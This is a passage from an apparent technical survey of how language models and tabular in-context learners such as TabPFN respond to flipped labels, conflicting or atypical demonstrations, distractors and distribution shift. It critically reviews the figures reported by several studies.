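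Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, can change how it responds to wrong labels. It raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with "foo" and "bar" as labels by 9.6 points, but made PaLM models worse at following flipped labels. When all the labels were flipped, accuracy against the correct labels went as low as 31 per cent without instruction tuning, while no instruction-tuned PaLM model fell clearly below 50 per cent. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's instruction-tuned family, reversed most of its answers.

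*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training with the opposite effect. The training prompts use arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model has to learn each symbol's meaning from the demonstrations. Although the training included no flipped labels, models of every size then followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did. Whether a model follows the demonstrations or its prior knowledge therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

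### Newer small models

Later experiments with small models do not show a steady trend with size. In the label-flipping test on Qwen2.5 models described earlier, the share of wrong labels that the models tolerated rose and then fell as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small language models film reviews with inverted labels. Their predictions matched the inverted labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one dataset and 52.6 per cent on another. Guessing at random between the two labels would do about as well, though the paper describes the result as partly following the demonstrations. As with the original GPT-3, inverted labels disrupted the models' usual answers without teaching them the new rule.

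The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero and treats it as evidence that models cannot learn inverted meanings. The rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted label. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the inverted labels perfectly.

None of these experiments includes the largest models of 2025 or 2026. If the trend that Wei and colleagues found has continued, those models should readily follow consistently flipped labels, but their later training could have made them more or less likely to do so.

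### One wrong demonstration among several

A model's prior knowledge complicates all of these results. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) removed most of the influence of prior knowledge by choosing tasks that a model cannot solve without demonstrations. They then made a single demonstration wrong, so that it conflicted with the other demonstrations instead of with the model's knowledge.

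In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. One prompt contains "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", then asks for "6 ? 3". The answer is 9 if the question mark means addition, as in three of the demonstrations, but 3 if it means subtraction, as in "7 ? 2 = 5". In the other task, made-up words stand for colours and objects. Three demonstrations might imply that "zandolex" means purple, while a fourth implies that it means blue.

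The experiments used two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which could reason step by step before answering. Without demonstrations, the models got 32 to 42 per cent of the arithmetic questions right, about what guessing among three operations would give, and at most 8 per cent of the made-up words. With four correct demonstrations, they got 82 to 99 per cent right on both tasks.

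One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case, on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct.

An ideal learner that expected occasional errors would hardly notice. Suppose each demonstration has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one is equally likely to use either of the other two operations. With three demonstrations for addition and one for subtraction, the odds in favour of addition are

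$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.05}\right)^{3-1}=324$$

to 1. With seven against one, they are about 34 million to 1. A learner that expected no errors at all would have no answer, because no single operation fits every demonstration. This is the same difficulty that regression models trained on noiseless prompts have with corrupted ones.

When the wrong demonstration turned a model's correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer followed the wrong operation it had been shown in 81 per cent of cases for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 71 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If the models had picked at random between the two incorrect operations, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

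The position of the wrong demonstration also changed how much accuracy the models lost, although the order of the demonstrations carries no information in these tasks. Jiao and colleagues measured the variance of the loss across positions and used it as evidence about the models' internal workings.

### Inside the models

To find out where a model represents the competing rules, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's internal vectors to predict whether a given operation occurs among the demonstrations. With one wrong demonstration, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Both operations do occur in the prompt, so representing both is not an error. The failure must come from how later layers weigh them.

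A second technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final read-off step to the vectors in earlier layers, to see which answer is already most likely there. For this test, the model had to name the operation instead of giving the result. Neither operation had a noticeable probability until the late layers. In the last layer shown, a single wrong demonstration lowered the correct operation's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong one's from 0 to 0.22. The correct operation was still more likely on average, but by a much smaller margin than a three-to-one majority of correct demonstrations would justify.

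Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. The heads they call vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular positions and change their output sharply when the demonstration there is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, are those whose support for the correct operation over the wrong one drops most when the wrong demonstration appears.

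If these heads cause errors, switching them off should improve accuracy. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on arithmetic prompts with one wrong demonstration, using the best result among runs that switched off 5, 8 or 10 heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads off | Susceptible heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | +8.5% | +10.3% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +1.9% | +1.9% | −0.4% |
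| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +11.1% | +4.3% | −0.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +4.6% | +2.0% | −0.9% |

The contrast with random heads suggests that the chosen heads contribute to the errors. But the improvement of "over 10%" that the paper emphasises is a relative gain in the best case. If the wrong demonstration lowered a model's accuracy from 83 to 60 per cent, a relative gain of 11 per cent would raise it only to about 67. Switching off vulnerability heads also reduced the variance across positions by 12 to 23 per cent, so most of the position effect must have other causes.

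The tasks seem to share some of the mechanism. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the arithmetic and made-up-word tasks had 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads in common, but only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Switching off susceptible heads found with the made-up words improved arithmetic accuracy by an average of 3.8 per cent.

### Methods that adapt to the demonstrations

In plain prompting, the model processes the demonstrations once. Some newer methods process them further, either by turning them into changes to the model's weights or by optimising the model's internal record of them. Changing the weights is not strictly in-context learning, but comparisons with plain prompting show how much wrong labels reduce each approach's accuracy.

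In *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025) train a generator, a separate network that converts each group of four demonstrations into an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. Their method, COMPAS, adds up the adapters, and the language model then receives only the query. They tested it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 demonstrations. In the last row of the table, four of the demonstrations appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one.

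| Accuracy on MMLU | Plain prompting | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.5% | 72.2% |
| 2 of 16 wrong | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| 4 of 16 wrong | 58.7% | 69.4% |
| Contradictory pairs | 57.9% | 68.4% |

Plain prompting lost 7.8 points when a quarter of the answers were wrong, or 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, compared with 0.11 for COMPAS. The 0.31 figure happens to equal the average sensitivity that Yoo and colleagues found on older models and different tasks. Accuracy fell gradually in both cases, but the test did not go beyond a quarter wrong labels.

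It is not obvious why wrong answers hurt performance here. Knowing the answer to one history question rarely helps with another, so the demonstrations cannot teach a false rule as flipped sentiment labels can. A model trained to continue text might instead treat the errors as a sign that the text is unreliable, and continue it with an unreliable answer.

Jukić and colleagues suggest that compressing the demonstrations reduces the influence of wrong ones. But they trained the generator on other MMLU questions, so the adapted model may depend less on the demonstrations in general, like the model in the first table that relies on prior knowledge. A test with entirely random answers would help distinguish these explanations. Small differences in accuracy also need cautious interpretation, because the paper reports the accuracy of plain prompting with 16 correct demonstrations as 66.5 per cent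 in some comparisons and 64.2 in others.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, run the demonstrations through the model once and store the key and value vectors that attention uses. They then use gradient descent to adjust these vectors, but not the model's weights, to help the model predict each demonstration's output. While the model predicts one demonstration's output, a mask hides the vectors that came from that demonstration, since otherwise the model could copy the answer.

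Researchers compared context tuning with plain prompting and prefix tuning while replacing a growing share of the demonstrations' answers with wrong options. Context tuning and prefix tuning both optimise stored vectors, but only context tuning derives them from the demonstrations. Context tuning was the most accurate of the three methods at error rates up to 75 per cent, both on MMLU and on a set of 26 language tasks.

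A method can stay ahead at every error rate only because it started ahead, so the size of its fall in accuracy matters more than its ranking. Even a small fall can mislead if correct demonstrations helped little. Lu and colleagues ran the 26 language tasks with GPT-2, and correct demonstrations raised its accuracy from 34.9 per cent to only 35.6 with plain prompting. Wrong labels therefore had less than a point of benefit to remove, and a flat curve would mean only that GPT-2 had learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. On MMLU, where they used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, correct demonstrations raised accuracy from 35.8 per cent to 41.2 with plain prompting and to 43.7 with context tuning, so wrong labels had more benefit to remove.

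Each MMLU question has four options. If 75 per cent of the demonstrated answers are wrong, and every wrong option is equally likely, each option appears as the answer a quarter of the time whether or not it is correct, so the answers are completely random. Any advantage that context tuning keeps at this error rate must come from something in the demonstrations other than filtering out the wrong answers, such as their format or subject matter, which Min and colleagues had found to be useful even when the labels were random.

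## Language models shown correct but atypical demonstrations

Demonstrations can mislead a language model even when all their labels are correct. An earlier section described a linear classifier that changed its answer after an adversary repeated one true example. Ordinary sentences can have a similar effect on a language model if their wording differs from the query's.

### New inputs with correct labels

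Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, rewrote the inputs of some demonstrations and gave each new input its correct label. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative. They also added irrelevant facts and reordered the premises in logic puzzles, and added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems. These changes did not affect the answers.

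The sentiment prompts contained 32 demonstrations, each with an instruction stating that the task was sentiment analysis. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered queries, averaged over 100 random selections. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are 2026 models.

| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | 50% altered | 75% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
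| Llama-2, 13 billion | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4, 2 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4, 31 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

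Accuracy fell slowly until about half the demonstrations were altered, then much faster. When all of them were altered, the smallest Llama-2 model scored almost 40 points lower than it did with no demonstrations. The accuracy of the largest 2026 models hardly changed, but the test was easy enough that several models answered every query correctly without demonstrations. It also probably had only 110 queries, because the scores without demonstrations are all multiples of 1/110.

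The altered demonstrations can fit two rules, either judging the sentiment of the whole sentence or reversing whatever the adjective suggests. Both rules give "negative" for "I can't say this film is wonderful", but they disagree on an ordinary query. A prompt with only altered demonstrations therefore doesn't fully determine the task, although the instruction should. Ordinary demonstrations contradict the reversal rule, but even when they made up a quarter of the demonstrations, the smallest Llama-2 model still got a fifth of the queries wrong.

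Qiu and colleagues also tested altered queries, which helps to show which rule each model followed.

| Model | Ordinary queries, altered demonstrations | Altered queries, no demonstrations | Altered queries, ordinary demonstrations | Altered queries, altered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 100.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
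| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 92.1 | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-4, 31 billion | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

After altered demonstrations, the Llama-2 model did well on altered queries and poorly on ordinary ones, which is consistent with having partly learned the reversal rule. The small Qwen3.5 model did the opposite, scoring 92.1 on ordinary queries and 15.8 on altered ones. A model that judged by the adjective and ignored the negation would score about the same. If Qwen3.5 did this, it looks robust in the first column because it learned little from the demonstrations.

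Without demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 79.1 per cent on altered queries. Ordinary demonstrations reduced this to 37.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 85.2 per cent when a quarter of the demonstrations were altered and to 99.2 per cent when all of them were. In both of these cases, accuracy on ordinary queries stayed at 100 per cent.

Qiu and colleagues replaced the inputs with neutral statements, such as "The sun rises in the east", to check whether any disruption would have done the same damage. With every input replaced, the smallest Llama-2 model still scored 85.6 per cent, and no Gemma-4 or Qwen3.5 model fell below 99.5 per cent. Relevant but unusual examples therefore did more harm than irrelevant ones.

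The position of the altered demonstrations also mattered, but its effect varied between models. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations altered, the smallest Llama-2 model did worst when the altered ones came last (58.1 per cent, against 72.9 per cent when they were in random positions). The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model did worst when they came first.

### Harder tasks

Altered demonstrations had little effect on easy logic puzzles but a larger effect on hard ones. The table shows accuracy on the hard puzzles, with eight demonstrations per prompt.

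| Model | No demonstrations | None altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-4, 4 billion | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-4, 31 billion | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The altered demonstrations were usually still much better than none. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model lost almost nothing here but lost 4.3 points on medium-difficulty puzzles, so small 2026 models can still do worse with altered demonstrations.

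The arithmetic test used only Llama-2 models, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. On the complex problems, altering every demonstration cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5 to 28.2 per cent but slightly improved the accuracy of the two larger models. On the simple problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the 7-billion model and 6.4 points for the 70-billion model, and rose by 1.5 points for the 13-billion model.

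### Strings, mazes and vending machines

To limit the influence of prior knowledge, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used artificial strings and puzzles. The study begins with a formal definition. A learner $f$ has learned a task from examples if its error on a new data set $E$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(f,E)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\gamma$$

for small $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, whatever distribution $E$ comes from, as long as it covers the same kind of input.

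This requirement is much stricter than "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, although de Wynter presents it as a rewording of that framework. In Valiant's framework, the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Here they may come from any distribution, including one that favours inputs the learner has almost never seen. The requirement is closer to Naim and colleagues' distribution-independent learning, which their transformers also failed to achieve.

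Eight of the nine tasks were yes-or-no questions. An automaton with a fixed number of states can solve most of the tasks, but others also need a memory stack. Random automata generated the data, and changing their transition probabilities produced the shift. The demonstrations came from one distribution, and the queries came from five, at distances of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 from it, where the distance is the largest difference between corresponding probabilities. The table gives the best accuracy for six tasks, averaged over models, and the average input length in characters.

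| Question | Best average accuracy | Length without shift | Length at largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 18 | 17 |
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 40 | 179 |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 86 | 567 |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 97 | 263 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 429 | 498 |
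| Is this vending-machine balance right? | 81% | 105 | 128 |

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt and several styles of instruction. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the entries, so the highest expected score was about 95 per cent.

Accuracy fell as the distance grew, with an average slope of −0.6. The slopes must be in percentage points per step through the list of settings, because the slope for demonstrations is 5.2, and gaining 5.2 points per demonstration would soon take accuracy past 100 per cent. On this reading, accuracy fell by an average of only about 2.4 points between the smallest and largest distances. It fell by about 7 points for reversed strings, the task whose inputs lengthened most. Because the inputs grew longer, it is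 hard to tell whether the models struggled with the unfamiliar patterns or with the length.

Chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include worked steps, lost about 5.6 points on average and about 11 with GPT-4o. De Wynter concludes that these prompts tie the model too closely to the demonstrations. Part of the loss may come from a 1,024-token limit on answers with worked steps. The sample solution for finding "abcabb" uses a full line of text for each character, so a 179-character string would need about three times the limit. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, and when de Wynter left them out, the extra sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see.

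Accuracy rose by about 5 points at each step from 0 to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations, and usually peaked at 50 or 100. Some of this gain came from learning the answer format. According to de Wynter, models remained sensitive to shift even with more demonstrations. However, the slopes by distance are averaged over all prompt lengths, so they do not show whether the loss grew or shrank as demonstrations were added.

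The small average loss is also weak evidence of robustness, because the models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Most of the questions had two equally common answers, and even among readable answers, average accuracy was only 53 to 58 per cent, depending on the prompt style. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but expects them to do better and still be sensitive to shift.

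### Irrelevant context and reasoning models

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested reasoning models on 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use, though they added irrelevant material to the prompt instead of unusual demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with a random chat history, and to 48.0 with "hard negatives", passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

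The paper's headline loss of up to 80 per cent comes from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with hard negatives. It is a relative fall in the harmonic mean, an average that one very low score can greatly reduce. On one customer-service test, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average over the 11 datasets fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with random documents and to 60.5 with hard negatives. They say random distractors are enough to disrupt alignment, but the fall they cite is the one with hard negatives.

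Whether training on distracting material helped depended on the training method. The researchers tried several methods on three open models, each with three kinds of distractor. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the average score in eight of the nine cases, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised it in eight. Adding a reward for picking out the useful passage raised it in all nine, though the size of the gain varied by model. With hard negatives, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 24.6 to 33.4, and a 30-billion-parameter one only from 41.6 to 44.4.

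### Which regression findings carry over

Zhang and colleagues predicted from regression theory that larger models tolerate larger shifts, and Qiu and colleagues' results with language models mostly agree. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model lost more accuracy on sentiment than the 13-billion-parameter one. The theory also attributes the benefit to the size of the attention heads, which these experiments did not isolate, so larger models may instead tolerate shifts better because they know more about sentiment.

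Results on regression also suggest that the demonstrations must specify the task unambiguously. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested this on Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, using pairs of people and companies. Accuracy was higher when each person was linked to only one company than when the link was ambiguous, and the gap generally widened with more demonstrations.

The evidence on how models learn from demonstrations is less clear. Some researchers had argued from work on regression that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in pretrained language models and found that the two changed the models' outputs differently, so they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* found that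 small transformers choose among functions they have already learned. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) report that language models can learn truly novel tasks from a prompt but do not fully overcome preferences from pretraining, so the account based on small transformers is at most partly right for language models.

The regression and Qwen2.5 results differ most under query shift. It did the least damage in regression, but ordinary demonstrations more than halved the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on altered sentences. The comparison is not quite fair, because enough regression demonstrations determine the right function for all inputs, while the ordinary film reviews did not show how to treat a negation.

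Testing other predictions requires knowledge of the training distribution. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a language model's accuracy collapses at twice its training range, or whether the model was trained on more tasks than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. Fine-tuning partly solves this problem, because researchers know what data they added. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on 3,200 decision problems. In one experiment, a transition probability lay between 0.5 and 1 in training and between 0.3 and 0.5 in testing. The model's choices fell short of the best possible result by 0 to 7 per cent, depending on the length of the problem. The loss was gradual, but the new problems may also have been easier, since their states changed less often.

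### Does broad pretraining cover everything?

A common reply to the regression results is that they are weak evidence about language models, which train on so much text that hardly anything lies outside it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gives this view a theoretical basis by showing that a model can infer the concept a prompt's examples share, even though the prompt does not look like ordinary text. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if pretraining is a mixture of tasks, demonstrations can efficiently identify one of them, even when the prompt differs greatly from the training text.

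Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the argument to instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", but a model trained on a lot of code may associate it with undoing a change. Let $t^*$ be the intended task, $t$ a competing one and $i$ the instruction. Leaving out the query, the odds in favour of the intended task are

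$$\frac{\pi(t^*)}{\pi(t)}\cdot\frac{p(i\mid t^*)}{p(i\mid t)}\cdot\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)},$$

where $\pi$ is how common each task was in pretraining. Suppose the tasks were equally common, the instruction favours the wrong one by 1,000 to 1, and each demonstration favours the right one by 4 to 1. The odds are about even after five demonstrations and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right task after ten. But if every demonstration comes with its own misleading instruction, and each of these favours the wrong task by 5 to 1, adding demonstrations makes matters worse.

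This fits one of de Wynter's results. Replacing the instructions with random words hurt accuracy badly at first, but with enough demonstrations most tasks came close to their usual scores. However, the theorem doesn't cover cases where pretraining never paired the instruction with the task, because $p(i\mid t^*)$ is then zero and no number of demonstrations can make up for it. Tong and colleagues instead assume a nonzero value derived from the model, and the result applies to a real model only if its predictions stay close to those of this idealised one.

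A task missing from pretraining also has zero probability, so demonstrations cannot select it. Tong and colleagues argue that a model may still perform it as a series of familiar steps if someone supplies the plan. But errors accumulate across the steps. With 50 steps and an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each, about 40 per cent of attempts would contain a mistake.

The near-perfect sentiment scores of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models are consistent with the reply, as is the observation in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness. But the same paper notes that modern language models remain vulnerable to many shifts that occur in use, including long contexts and conversations with many turns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds to this list new dialects, laws, software interfaces and tools,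 some of which did not exist when the training text was collected.

The reply also does not cover shifts between the demonstrations and the query within a prompt. "I can't say this film is wonderful" is ordinary English, and most of the models could classify such sentences well without demonstrations. The smallest Llama-2 model scored above 90 per cent on both ordinary and altered queries without demonstrations, but fell to about 50 per cent when the demonstrations were of one kind and the query was of the other. Broader pretraining data would not obviously prevent this, because the model could already classify both kinds.

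## In-context learners for tables and robots

Broad pretraining often lets a language model answer correctly without any demonstrations. Some other systems rely much more on their demonstrations, including tabular models, which predict one column of a table from labelled rows in the prompt, and robots that work out what to do from a recording of the task.

### Predicting from a table

The best-known in-context learner for tables is TabPFN, a transformer. Its demonstrations might be past loan applicants, with a record of who repaid, and its query might be a new applicant. The user supplies the table as a prompt, without training the model. The usual alternative is boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees fitted to that table.

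According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), TabPFN's row limit grew from 1,000 in version 1 to 10,000 in version 2 and 100,000 in version 2.5. Version 2 was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 report on version 3.5, so the results below mostly concern older versions.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) explain in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* how the training tables are made. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects, in which each value is a weighted combination of its causes plus noise. Some values become the table's columns, and one becomes the column to predict. After millions of such tables, the model approximates the Bayesian prediction

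$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled rows and $\theta$ is one possible graph with its weights.

No real table comes from this program, so every practical use involves a shift from the training distribution. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, have no built-in assumptions about real feature distributions. Their benchmark results suggest that the synthetic tables are varied enough to make up for this. But in standard training, the labelled rows and the queries always come from the same graph, which doesn't prepare the model for queries that differ from the labelled rows.

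### New rows unlike the old ones

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) examined 14 datasets, half of them ordinary tables and half images or text converted into numbers. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type and the new rows came from different elevations. It fell by 15.6 points on heart disease data and by less than 5 on five other datasets. It rose by 2.3 points on diabetes patient data and by 9.4 on Adult, an income dataset.

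Part of their theory may explain why the effects vary so much. If a query resembles none of the labelled rows, a single attention layer spreads its weight over the whole table and gives every such query the same prediction. Accuracy then depends on how many of the new rows belong to the predicted class. In the Adult test, the new rows described women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so always predicting "low income" would be right more often than before. The argument assumes one layer and an extreme shift, so it at most describes a tendency of these models.

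The Covertype result looks like a collapse, but it may not meet the definition, which also requires a reference method that stays accurate. Nobody knows how well the old Covertype rows could predict the new ones, whereas Naim and colleagues knew the function behind the data in their 10-dimensional synthetic test.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses with nine models on three datasets. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. This metric is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest drop was on a dataset where the new rows came from households at a different poverty level.

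These figures may understate the problem. In one dataset, the main change was in how common each label was, which can make the predicted probabilities wrong without affecting the ranking. That dataset also had only 278 familiar test rows, so chance alone could move its ROC-AUC by about 0.03.

### When old rows go out of date

Old rows can also mislead a model when the relation between a table's columns has changed. They then act like corrupted demonstrations, although their labels were correct at the time. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* that TabPFN v2 performed poorly under such changes. They recommended it for small, balanced tables in which only the inputs shift, and boosted trees for general use.

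*CaDrift* (2026) tested TabPFN on simulated data streams in which the rule linking inputs to labels changed every 500 rows. TabPFN's context held the latest 1,000 rows, so once it was full, at least half of it always followed an earlier rule. Accuracy dropped after the first change of rule, but a change in the inputs alone caused no visible drop.

Choosing the labelled rows most similar to the query does not necessarily help. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on industrial datasets split by date, this method often selects outdated rows whose labels no longer apply. Updating the labelled rows regularly addresses this more directly. *StreamTab* (2026) compared TabPFN with LightGBM at predicting new links in changing networks, giving both fresh labelled rows at the same times. TabPFN was more accurate in 35 of 39 comparisons, even though LightGBM was refitted at every update.

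Drift-Resilient TabPFN is trained to predict how data change over time. Helli and colleagues let some of the weights in each synthetic graph vary over time. A second random graph takes the date as input and determines how much each of these weights changes, so several can change together. Each row includes its date, and the model learns to predict later rows from earlier ones.

Suppose a feature's effect was 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. A method that pools all the rows would estimate about 2, and one that uses only the latest year would estimate 3. A model trained on drifting tables could continue the trend to 4.

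The table compares the model's result on each measure with the best competing result, for rows later than any in the prompt. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Measure | 8 synthetic datasets, best competitor | 8 synthetic datasets, Drift-Resilient | 10 real datasets, best competitor | 10 real datasets, Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
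| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Training on drift barely improved the ranking on real data, where ordinary TabPFN already had a ROC-AUC of 0.820, compared with about 0.796 for the best boosted trees. The new model's accuracy still fell from 0.814 on rows from the training period to 0.736 on later ones. Its better calibration may be more useful, because it makes the model less likely to be confidently wrong.

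When Nguyen and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on their 14 datasets, accuracy on the shifted rows was 1.4 points lower on average. Many of those shifts, such as changes in picture style, are unrelated to time, so the test fell outside the model's training range. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which the synthetic training tables include hidden common causes, shifted query features, and both seasonal and gradual drift.

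### Wrong labels and altered rows

Tabular models tolerate random label errors well. In simulations in *TabPFN* (2025) with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the model nearly matched the best possible classifier when it had at least 5,000 rows. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found no loss of ROC-AUC on data with two informative features when up to 35 per cent of labels were flipped. *TabICLv2* (2026) replaced up to half the labels in six real datasets with random ones, and its model tended to lose less accuracy than tree-based methods did.

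The choice of measure explains part of this. If a share $\eta$ of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, a row whose true probability of "yes" is $p$ has a recorded "yes" with probability

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p.$$

Flipping fewer than 50 per cent of the labels at random keeps all the rows in the same order of probability, so a model could learn the wrong labels perfectly and still have the same ROC-AUC. But its probabilities would be wrong. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68. This would affect a user who sets insurance prices, though it might not affect one who only needs a ranking.

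TabPFN's synthetic training tables contain noise, which probably also helps make it robust, much as training on corrupted prompts did for the regression models.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on deliberately altered versions of 49 datasets. TabPFN's average score was higher under every alteration. "Hub poisoning", the attack with the largest gap, lowered TabPFN's score from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. But TabPFN's score fell slightly more than XGBoost's under all three distortions that changed feature values while keeping their order, so its lead in those cases came from a higher starting score.

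### Detecting failure in a table

Users can't tell a wrong prediction in a table from a correct one just by looking at it, so they need a warning. Nguyen and colleagues' method, CALD, briefly retrains the model's last layers to stay correct on some labelled rows while changing its predictions on the new rows. When the new rows resemble the labelled ones, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled rows stays high. CALD raises an alarm if that error falls unusually low, which suggests that the new rows differ from the labelled ones.

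With TabICL, CALD detected the seven harmful shifts 95 per cent of the time on average, but it raised false alarms for 43 per cent of batches with harmless shifts. Monitoring only the model's confidence detected the harmful shifts equally often but raised false alarms for 55 per cent of the harmless batches. The failures were therefore easier to detect than the paper suggests, provided someone monitors a whole batch of predictions.

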